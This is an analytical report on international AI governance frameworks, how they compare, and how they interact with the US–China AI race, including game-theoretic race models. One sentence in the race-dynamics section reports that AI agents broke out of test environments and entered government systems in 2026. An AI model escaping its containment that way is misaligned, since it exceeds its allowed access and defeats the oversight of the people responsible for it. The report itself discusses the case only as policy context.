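# International AI governance frameworks and the national AI race

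## The frameworks, the AI race and what coexistence would mean

International AI governance frameworks are the principles, strategies, treaties and laws that international bodies adopt to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. The oldest intergovernmental framework dates from May 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles. The European Union, the African Union, the United Nations and the Council of Europe have since produced their own. Over the same years, the United States and China each made leadership in AI a national goal, and other governments set out to keep up. The frameworks and the competition clearly coexist, but it is much harder to establish whether the frameworks affect the competition.

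### The bodies and their main texts

The OECD collects and compares data on its members' policies and issues recommendations that it cannot enforce. The first signatories of its AI principles were the 36 countries that then belonged to the OECD and six partners: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). *AI Watch*, by the law firm White & Case, counted 46 governments by July 2021. It also traced the AI principles of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, to the OECD text. China belongs to the G20 but not the OECD, so it has indirectly accepted a version of the principles. The OECD revised its principles in May 2024. It also runs the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which by its count has had 46 member countries since February 2026, with Senegal the only one in Africa.

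The United Nations has 193 member states, including the United States and China. All of them can vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are recommendations. The Security Council can issue orders that bind all members, but the United States and China are two of the five states that can veto them. The UN's main AI texts are General Assembly resolutions. One, of March 2024, called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Another, of August 2025, set up a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. That week Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said on stage that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026). There is still wide interest in AI at the UN. The Center on International Cooperation, in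 *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), noted that 128 of the 194 speeches at the Assembly's general debate that September raised AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

The European Union is the only one of these bodies that can legislate directly. Its 27 member states have given it the power to pass regulations that apply in all of them without a national vote. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, places duties on the makers and users of systems it classes as high-risk, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act covers any company that offers AI on the European market, including American and Chinese developers.

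The African Union, with 55 member states, can draft treaties for its members to ratify but has no general power to legislate for them. Its ministers endorsed a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024. It is largely a plan for development and for helping countries gain the skills, data and computing power to use and govern AI. The strategy leaves each government to write its own policy.

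The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024.

These texts differ in legal force. Soft law consists of commitments that states accept but cannot be legally forced to keep. Digital Policy Alert's entry, *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the OECD Principles as "non-binding", so a government that ignored them would face criticism from its peers but no legal action. Binding law legally obliges states or companies to comply. Under the AI Act, a company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A treaty is also binding, but only on the states that ratify it, and a state that expects a treaty to weaken its position against a rival can stay out.

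Few officials expect binding global rules. Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, told the Geneva meeting that such rules were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Two months later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

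The main dates fall close together.

| Year | International frameworks | National competition |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OECD adopts its AI Principles (May); G20 endorses a version of them (June) | US president orders a national effort to maintain American leadership in AI (February) |
| 2021–22 | UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopts a recommendation on AI ethics (November 2021) | United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China (October 2022) |
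| 2023 | G7 countries agree a code of conduct for AI developers (October); 28 countries, including the United States and China, sign a declaration at the first AI safety summit (November) | United States tightens its chip restrictions (October) |
| 2024 | UN General Assembly passes its March resolution; African Union endorses its strategy (July); AI Act enters into force (August); Council of Europe opens its treaty for signature (September) | United States bans sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need (December) |
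| 2025 | UN General Assembly creates the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue (August) | Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model (January); White House publishes its plan "Winning the Race" (July) |
| 2026 | Global Dialogue first meets (July); United States and China agree to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents (September); Britain proposes a "Manchester Compact" (November) | United States approves sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip (January); Chinese company Moonshot releases Kimi K3 (July) |

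### Race dynamics

"Race dynamics" means the pressure on each state to move faster, or to take fewer precautions, because it fears that a rival will get ahead. The pressure comes from fear, so a state that is comfortably in front can face it as much as one that is behind.

The US government put "race" in the title of its AI plan. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, as arguing that "every month counts" because the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China. China's official documents are as ambitious. Its 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Kyle Chan wrote in testimony to the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the country's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. But Chan also described the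 2017 plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative as efforts to put AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories and schools. China may therefore be racing mostly to spread the technology, while the United States races to build the strongest model. A framework that slowed one of these races might not affect the other.

The race's pressure on precautions is clearest in the debate about slowing AI development. After AI agents broke out of test environments and entered government systems in 2026, several American developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported some kind of slowdown. Neither Washington nor Beijing seemed willing to follow, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a limit, writing that democracies can slow down only as far as US companies' lead over China allows, because a longer pause would let Chinese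 projects pull ahead.

Qian disputes that reasoning in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that many Americans see China's electricity, data and engineers as signs that it is about to catch up, although none of these makes up for its shortage of advanced chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little use for training models without the chips. If Qian is right, measures to widen the lead would not make the United States more relaxed about regulation or bring the caution that their supporters promise.

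The race is real, but each government also seems to weigh it against trade, industry and the profits of its own firms. Sacks pushed for looser limits on Nvidia's foreign sales while warning that every month mattered in the race. When Washington approved the H200 for sale to China, Beijing told its companies to hold off, to protect its own chip industry. 80,000 Hours, which describes both episodes, argues for keeping chips out of China. Anthropic argues the same in a post on AI leadership in 2028, but it competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

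### Where the competitors stand in late 2026

American companies make the most capable public models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google's new model scored 61 on the firm's Intelligence Index on 18 November. That put it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

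China's best models are mostly open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters and anyone can download and run the models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 47.

Several groups measure the gap in time, because scores do not show how long the laggard would need to catch up. They look up when the leading models first reached the trailing models' best score. The research group Epoch AI, on its page *Open-weight models*, put the lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For cyber capabilities in October 2026, it found a lag of six to seven months, and the best open model was the Chinese GLM-5.3. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months on cyber tasks in its *Frontier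 AI Trends Report*. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months for Chinese models across dozens of tests. A longer series by Epoch AI, which also counts closed Chinese models, shows an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, and no Chinese model at the frontier in that time.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a very different impression. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead. MeriTalk, covering the same report, dates this gap to March 2026 and adds that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. A difference of a few percent in score can represent months of work, so the figures are less contradictory than they look. They do conflict on whether a Chinese model has ever led, and the answer depends on which tests one trusts. A fair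 estimate of the lag for the most capable Chinese open-weight models in late 2026 is four to seven months, and Ahmed reports that it may grow to nine as chip restrictions take effect.

In a Bloomberg Businessweek test carried by El Financiero, seven models built the same online coffee shop, and most produced a fully working site. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model, cost $11.91. This price difference helps explain why American firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models.

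The American lead rests largely on computing power. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. It also hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025. China leads in research publications, patents and industrial robots.

Europe is far behind the United States and China. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported in October that the French company's model was the best from outside those two countries. It scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, below open models from four Chinese companies. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index, as PYMNTS reported in *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, so the 38 is not directly comparable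 with the November scores. By Downing's ranking, no African developer has a model at even Mistral's level. For most African governments the pressing question is access. The ITU counts 2.2 billion people worldwide still offline.

Europe and Africa therefore take part in these negotiations mainly as markets, users and rule-makers. The United States and China are the states that could slow the race by changing their own conduct.

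### Four meanings of "coexist"

A framework and a race can exist side by side in quite different ways, and the word "coexist" hides the differences.

The frameworks and the AI race may coexist through separation, in which both continue because the frameworks do not cover what states compete over. The United States has adhered to the OECD Principles since 2019, and nothing in them prevented it from beginning to restrict chip exports in 2022.

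A framework may instead act as a constraint, making a state do something it would not otherwise have done. The AI Act, for instance, restricts police in EU countries to a short list of cases in which they can use live facial recognition in public places.

Competition can also cause erosion, in which a body weakens, delays or abandons its framework. The most obvious possible example is the EU's postponement of some of the AI Act's rules after companies complained that the Act would hold European firms back.

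Lastly, a state may promote a framework to gain ground on its rivals. Stokel-Walker found that a Chinese state-backed academy leads the work on an ITU system for testing AI models. Whoever writes such tests has a large say in which products count as safe and trustworthy abroad. A framework that serves one state's ambitions can still be a good one, and the testing work may also be useful to everyone.

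More than one of these can hold for the same framework at once. To tell them apart, the same four questions apply to each case:

1. Do the racing states accept the framework?
2. Does it touch what they compete over: chips, the training of models, the pace of development, military use?
3. Has any state acted differently because of it?
4. Has competition changed the framework?

A state's acceptance of a framework is weak evidence on its own, particularly if the framework is soft law, because a promise that nobody can enforce is easy to make. If a framework leaves out everything in the second question, the likely verdict is separation, however many states have signed it. The AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes.

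The third question is the hardest to answer because it requires knowing what a state would have done without the framework. By May 2023 governments had reported more than 1,000 policy initiatives in line with the OECD Principles, according to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*. Many of those governments would presumably have written AI policies anyway, and the count doesn't show which policies the Principles caused. Better evidence would be a state that gave up something it wanted and cited the framework as its reason, or that changed course soon after the rule took effect while similar states outside the framework did not.

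The fourth question has a similar difficulty, because governing bodies delay rules for ordinary reasons as well as competitive ones. For example, the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the AI Act were late. A delay counts as erosion only to the extent that fear of falling behind caused it.

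## What the principles say and how they compare

A framework can restrain competing states only if its wording covers something they want to do. Eight texts contain most of the international commitments on AI. They share a vocabulary and, in places, whole sentences, and their supporters often describe them as converging. But the same words put different duties on different people, and the texts barely cover military systems or the size of the models that companies train.

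### Who has to obey

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for anyone who builds or operates AI and five recommendations for governments. The OECD expects adhering governments to "do their best" to carry it out. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, covers more topics, including culture and the environment. Governments apply it "on a voluntary basis".

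The three UN texts date from 2024 and are not binding either. *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (General Assembly resolution 78/265) is the broadest. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (General Assembly resolution 78/311) deals with help for developing countries. The *Global Digital Compact* covers digital technology in general, with one part on AI.

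The only two binding texts are European. The AI Act applies directly to companies and public authorities. Most articles of the Council of Europe's convention (2024) instead require each ratifying state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so companies have no obligations under them until their government acts. Governments must apply the convention to public authorities and to contractors working for them. For other private firms, they can either apply its principles or take "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this different treatment of public and private bodies to the treaty's negotiation inside the Council of Europe.

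The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is a plan for 2025 to 2030 with fifteen areas of action, including skills, datasets, research and technical standards.

The two tables below compare the texts on eight points.

| Text | Legal force | Human oversight | Transparency | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | Non-binding | One of the safeguards that developers and operators should build in | Meaningful information; people can challenge harmful outputs | Robust throughout the lifecycle; means to override or retire systems, "as appropriate" |
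| UNESCO Recommendation | Voluntary | "Final human determination" in irreversible or life-and-death decisions | People should know when AI informs a decision and be able to ask why | Avoid and eliminate safety and security risks |
| UN General Assembly, 78/265 | Non-binding | Encourages review of automated decisions | Encourages notice, explanation and labelling of AI content | Encourages testing before deployment and reporting of incidents |
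| UN General Assembly, 78/311 | Non-binding | No clause | AI should be "explainable" | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| United Nations, Global Digital Compact | Non-binding | General commitment | General commitment | Scientific panel to assess risks |
| EU AI Act | Binding on companies and public bodies | People must be able to monitor, override and stop high-risk systems | Instructions for high-risk systems; disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | Risk management for high-risk systems; extra duties for the largest general-purpose models |
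| Council of Europe convention | Binding on states that ratify | States must set requirements suited to the risk | States must set requirements, including on identifying AI content | States must assess risks and promote reliability |
| African Union strategy | Policy plan | Independent national institutions to watch over AI use | Regulation to promote transparency and accountability | Technical standards and a centre of excellence on safety |

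| Text | Human rights | Development and access | Military and national security | Limit on computing power or pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | Respect throughout the lifecycle, including labour rights | Governments should foster an "inclusive" ecosystem | No clause | None |
| UNESCO Recommendation | The foundation of the text; no social scoring or mass surveillance | Advanced countries owe the least advanced "solidarity" | Aims at "peaceful use"; no general exemption | None; the method must suit the aim |
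| UN General Assembly, 78/265 | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Help for developing countries, including with computing | Non-military domain only | None |
| UN General Assembly, 78/311 | General duty of respect | The main subject | "Does not touch" military AI | None |
| United Nations, Global Digital Compact | "Full enjoyment of human rights" as an aim | Closing digital divides | Non-military domain only | None |
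| EU AI Act | Bans on some uses; rights assessments by some users of high-risk systems | Help for small firms, mainly inside the EU | Excludes systems used exclusively for these purposes | No cap; extra duties above 10^25 operations |
| Council of Europe convention | The main purpose, with remedies and complaints | Encourages help for states outside the treaty | Excludes defence; states may exempt national security | None; states must consider banning certain uses |
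| African Union strategy | African Charter and international law | The main purpose | Discusses the risks and proposes an expert group | None; an ethics board to review large systems |

### One word, several duties

Almost every text calls for human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the employer using the software to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

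The convention uses "oversight" in two senses. Under Article 8, governments must ensure that oversight requirements "tailored to the specific contexts and risks" are in place, and each government decides what that means for a job-ranking system. Article 26 concerns oversight of the state itself, by independent bodies that check whether it is keeping the treaty.

The softer texts set weaker standards for human oversight. The OECD gives "capacity for human agency and oversight" as an example of a safeguard, to be applied as suits the context. The UN General Assembly encourages states to promote oversight "through review of automated decisions", which an appeals desk could provide after the software has rejected an applicant. UNESCO extends the idea to "inclusive public oversight", meaning oversight by society as well as by individual operators. The African Union calls for independent national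 institutions that can enforce standards and give people redress. A government outside the EU could support oversight in all of these forums and still let employers use software that nobody can stop.

The meaning of "inclusive" varies even more. The OECD mostly applies it to groups within a society and the shape of a country's own digital economy. UNESCO applies it both within countries and between them, since the most advanced countries "have a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced". The African Union applies it to rural areas, women and speakers of neglected languages, and also to African participation in international negotiations. Its strategy points out that most meetings on AI governance take place in expensive cities in developed countries, so African officials often cannot afford to attend.

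UN General Assembly resolution 78/311 applies the word "non-discriminatory" to trade, calling for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" across the life cycle of AI systems. The resolution does not mention chips, but a government facing American export controls could cite this clause against them. That argument would be weak, because the resolution does not define discrimination and calls for transfers of technology only "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the country that owns the technology free to refuse.

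### Rights and risk, development and access

The European texts focus on the people AI systems affect. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, so the maker of a bank's credit-scoring software must manage its risks and document how it works, and an applicant who is refused a loan can ask for an explanation of the decision. Under the convention, where a system can significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that people get enough information to contest a decision and have an authority to complain to. The duties increase with the risk, so most AI software, which falls into no risk category under the Act, faces few rules or none.

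The UN and African texts start with an earlier problem, which is that a country may have no such software, or only software built for somewhere else. The opening resolution of 78/265 is to bridge "the artificial intelligence and other digital divides". The African Union gives figures for the divide: 40 percent of Africans used the internet in 2023, up from 20 percent in 2015, and only 30 countries had all the world's supercomputers. The strategy's leading principle is "Local First", which means African AI should deal with African problems such as food security and healthcare. It also treats dependence as a danger in itself, warning that AI from outside the continent could weaken national sovereignty.

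This division between the two groups is only rough. UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 contains one of the bluntest human rights clauses, calling on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The African strategy includes a commitment to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and cites the AI Act as an example of emerging good practice. UNESCO belongs about equally to both groups.

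The OECD text sits between them and is the friendliest to business. Its first recommendation to governments is to invest in research and development, and its preamble refers to "turning AI trustworthiness into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". It is the oldest of the frameworks, and it already presented responsible AI as a way to win customers. That may be part of why states with very different ambitions found it easy to accept.

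### How far the texts converge

The idea that the world's AI principles agree comes from a set of studies that counted them. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena sorted the contents of 84 documents from companies, governments and other bodies under common headings. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. They also found that documents sharing a principle often differed on what it meant, whom it bound and how to carry it out.

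Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 prominent documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and found eight common themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, and human control of technology in 69 percent. These results differ from the earlier one partly because the teams chose different documents and partly because they defined their headings more or less broadly, and almost any set of documents will converge if the headings are broad enough. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues reviewed a larger sample of 200 documents in *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) and identified 17 principles.

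These counts are now mostly of historical interest. Most of the documents were voluntary, many came from companies, and the collections predate both the AI Act and the convention. The counts also give equal weight to a promise and a legal duty. More recent comparisons cover who takes part and whom the rules bind. In September 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven international initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD Principles and the drafting of the convention. Seven countries had joined all seven, and 118 had joined none. Legal scholars such as Stoyanova have examined which activities of which bodies the convention covers.

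The best evidence for convergence is the definition of AI. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition, which now describes a machine that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", whether those are forecasts, text, advice or choices. Article 2 of the convention repeats this almost word for word, changing "can influence" to "may influence", and the AI Act uses most of the same phrases. Because the definitions are so similar, a company does not have to work out again in each place whether its product counts as AI. UNESCO declined to give a single definition, saying that it "would need to change over time".

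There is also some agreement on prohibitions. UNESCO advises against using AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their general behaviour or character, and the AI Act bans most forms of it. UNESCO also opposes mass surveillance, but the Act bans only particular practices, such as indiscriminately collecting images from the internet to build face-recognition databases.

Some of the agreement comes from borrowing, so the similar wording of the eight texts does not reflect eight separate judgements that the wording is right. UNESCO gave technical support for drafting the African strategy, which cites UNESCO's guidelines. The UN General Assembly took note of the same guidelines in resolution 78/265. In Europe the overlap is deliberate. EU members apply EU rules among themselves on matters that the convention covers, and the European Commission (2025) has proposed that the EU itself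 become a party to it.

The frameworks therefore converge on vocabulary, the definition of AI and a few prohibited uses, but not on duties. A developer that did everything the UN texts request would still be far from complying with the AI Act.

### Military and national-security uses

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by armies, intelligence agencies or private contractors. The word "exclusively" means that other uses of the same system are still covered. If a company sells a system to both an army and hospitals, the hospital version has to comply. If an army lends a targeting system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, that use comes under the Act. Most of the race for military advantage still falls outside it.

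The convention treats defence and national security differently. Under Article 3(4), matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to national security activities, but it may choose to. Those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. This condition mostly restates obligations the state already has.

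UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 limits its definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to systems "in the non-military domain". However, its clause on systems that cannot comply with human rights law mentions only "artificial intelligence systems", so a lawyer could argue that the clause also covers military systems. The argument seems weak because the rest of the text deals with sustainable development, and no state with an advanced army is likely to accept it.

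Resolution 78/311 explicitly "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". The Compact's commitments also apply only "in the non-military domain". The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), which contains the Compact, does address military AI, but it commits states only to continue assessing the risks and opportunities.

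The OECD Recommendation has no clause that includes or excludes military AI. A government could apply the principles to its armed forces, but it would not break them by choosing not to.

The two remaining texts do touch on military uses. UNESCO aims at "the peaceful use of AI systems" and adds that, "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". An autonomous weapon that chooses its own targets would plainly violate this principle, although the sentence also applies to hospitals, and "as a rule" allows exceptions. The African Union's strategy goes into more detail on how AI could start or worsen a war. It describes a feedback loop in which a system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side raises its military readiness, and the other responds in kind. To address these risks, it proposes only an expert group, more research and a stronger African voice in international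 talks.

Both binding texts exclude defence, and only voluntary ones criticise military uses. That fits the idea that states protect what they compete over, but there are also institutional reasons. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excludes national defence from its remit, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. These exclusions would probably have appeared without any AI race. The UN resolutions also leave out military AI, which is harder to explain this way because peace and security are central to the UN's work. The omission presumably made it easier for the rival powers to agree on the rest.

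### Limits on computing power and capability

None of the texts limits how capable a model may be or how much computing power a developer may use to train it. The AI Act comes closest, because it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. It therefore presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". A cluster of 10,000 chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second would reach the threshold in less than twelve days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also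 put a model below the threshold in the same class for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold as technology advances.

A developer in this class has four main duties under Article 55. It must test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and it must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Publishing the model's weights does not exempt the developer, which matters for the Chinese companies that release their best models openly. The developer must also meet the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data.

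Developers do not need a licence or prior approval to train a model above the threshold. The rule adds no requirements at 10^26 or 10^27 operations beyond those that apply at 10^25. A company could avoid the rule by keeping its model out of the EU. The threshold also does not count the chips a country owns or the computing power companies use to run models after training, although running many copies of a capable model may matter as much to a rival as training it.

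The Commission does have one strong power, which is to restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal from the market if the model poses a serious risk. A developer could lose its European customers as a result, but these measures would not remove the model from the developer's data centres or home market, where a government in a race would want it most.

The Act and the convention also leave out much of the work that produces new models. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Article 3(3) of the convention exempts research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. Its parties should still exchange information, "as appropriate", about risks from research. The nonbinding texts cover earlier stages of development. The two General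 Assembly resolutions start the life cycle at "pre-design", and the OECD includes planning, data collection and model building.

Two other provisions could be read as limits. The convention requires each state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but a state could comply by considering the question and banning nothing. UNESCO asks that no process in an AI system's life cycle go beyond what is necessary for a legitimate aim. Strictly applied, that could rule out training a model far larger than its purpose requires, but any developer could justify the size by choosing a more ambitious aim.

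The African Union proposes an independent ethics board to review applications from groups "seeking to develop novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies. Its strategy is the only one of the eight texts that proposes a review before development begins. But the strategy does not define "large-scale" or give the board any power to reject applications. The board also could not do much about the models that Africans mostly use, since American and Chinese companies develop them elsewhere.

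The same strategy lists the shortage of powerful computers among the main barriers to African AI, and the UN General Assembly wants developing countries to be able to "harness data and compute resources". If governments carried out these requests in full, the world would have more computing power, spread across more countries.

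## When competing states keep to shared rules

A government can want a limit on AI development and still refuse to sign one, or sign it and later break it, because it benefits mostly from its rivals' caution and its own puts it at a disadvantage. Economists and political scientists study this problem with simple games, which help show when a promise is enough to keep states to a rule and when penalties or inspections are also needed.

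### One race at three levels of danger

Suppose two states are developing the same powerful technology. Each can keep a safety rule, such as testing every model before release, or rush. If both keep the rule or both rush, each gains 5, in some unit that combines wealth and security. If only one rushes, it gains 9 and the other gains 1. Each state would lose L in a disaster, whoever caused it. The chance of a disaster is 5 percent if both keep the rule, 25 percent if one rushes and 30 percent if both do.

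Each state's expected payoff is its gain minus L times the chance of disaster. At L = 10, for example, a state that rushes alone gets 9 − (0.25 × 10) = 6.5.

| Cost of a disaster to each state | Both keep the rule | Only one rushes: payoff to the rusher | Only one rushes: payoff to the other | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 10 | 4.5 each | 6.5 | −1.5 | 2 each |
| L = 40 | 3 each | −1 | −9 | −7 each |
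| L = 100 | 0 each | −16 | −24 | −25 each |

At L = 10, each state does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. It gets 6.5 instead of 4.5 if the rival keeps the rule, and 2 instead of −1.5 if the rival rushes. Both states therefore rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 4.5 each if both had kept the rule. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both states may sincerely favour the rule for this reason, but promising to keep it makes no difference, because each does better by breaking the promise even if it trusts the other completely.

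At L = 40, each state does best by copying its rival. Keeping the rule gives it a payoff of 3 instead of −1 if the rival keeps it, but −9 instead of −7 if the rival rushes. Both states may therefore keep the rule, or both may race and end up much worse off. The outcome depends on trust, but a state should keep the rule even if it sees only a one-in-three chance that its rival will.

At L = 100, a state always does better by keeping the rule, even against a rival that rushes (−24 instead of −25). The better choice changes at L = 20 and L = 80.

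Soft law can help when L is between 20 and 80. It has no penalties and so leaves the payoffs unchanged, but it can change what each state expects the other to do. Common definitions, published reports and regular meetings between officials give a government some evidence about whether its rival is keeping the rule. That evidence makes no difference when L is below 20, and a state hardly needs it when L is above 80.

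Nobody knows the true value of L, so governments act on their own estimates. If one government puts L at 10 and the other at 40, the first will rush whatever the other does, and the second, expecting this, will rush too. Evidence that changed the first government's estimate would then do more good than another promise. This is one argument for joint scientific assessments, such as those the UN's new scientific panel is due to produce, and for accident warnings like those the planned US-China incident channel would carry.

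Governments seem to differ on how dangerous AI is. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In the example's terms, Hegseth's L is low compared with the prize for speed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect many policymakers to dismiss the danger of AI far cleverer than people as science fiction, because they have no experience of it.

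### More competitors and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

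A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any team's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of disaster of ε. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

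By this formula, with μ = 2 and full enmity, two teams would take every precaution, while five teams would run a 60 percent risk of disaster. Halving the enmity would cut the five teams' risk to 20 percent. More competitors usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill counts for a lot. Only weak teams skip precautions in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

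More surprisingly, giving teams more information can make disaster more likely. With two teams, μ = 2 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any skill levels, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions to stay ahead.

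This is compatible with the two-state example, in which information helps, because the two cases involve different kinds of information. Armstrong and his co-authors consider what teams know about each other's strength, whereas trust depends on what states know about each other's conduct. A good inspection scheme would confirm that a rival tests its models but would not reveal how capable they are. Public benchmark rankings show much about capability but little about conduct.

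The model also assumes a single winner and teams that choose their safety levels without any agreement. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, models states that must decide whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the trailing state gambles on cutting corners to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. A narrow lead over a very hostile rival may therefore be especially dangerous. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the American ones by perhaps four to seven months, but how hostile the two governments are in the model's sense is a matter of judgement.

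### What good compliance proves

States that sign treaties mostly seem to keep them, and scholars disagree about what that means for harder agreements. The lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that governments generally tend to comply. Officials are short of time, so they follow an agreed rule instead of repeatedly reassessing whether it is worthwhile. Treaties also take years to negotiate, during which ministries, legislators and pressure groups work out what their country's interests are and sometimes change their minds. Finally, officials feel bound by law. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty in the way, the United States would have made some limited military or political response. Building one in breach of the 1972 treaty would have damaged all aspects of relations between the two countries.

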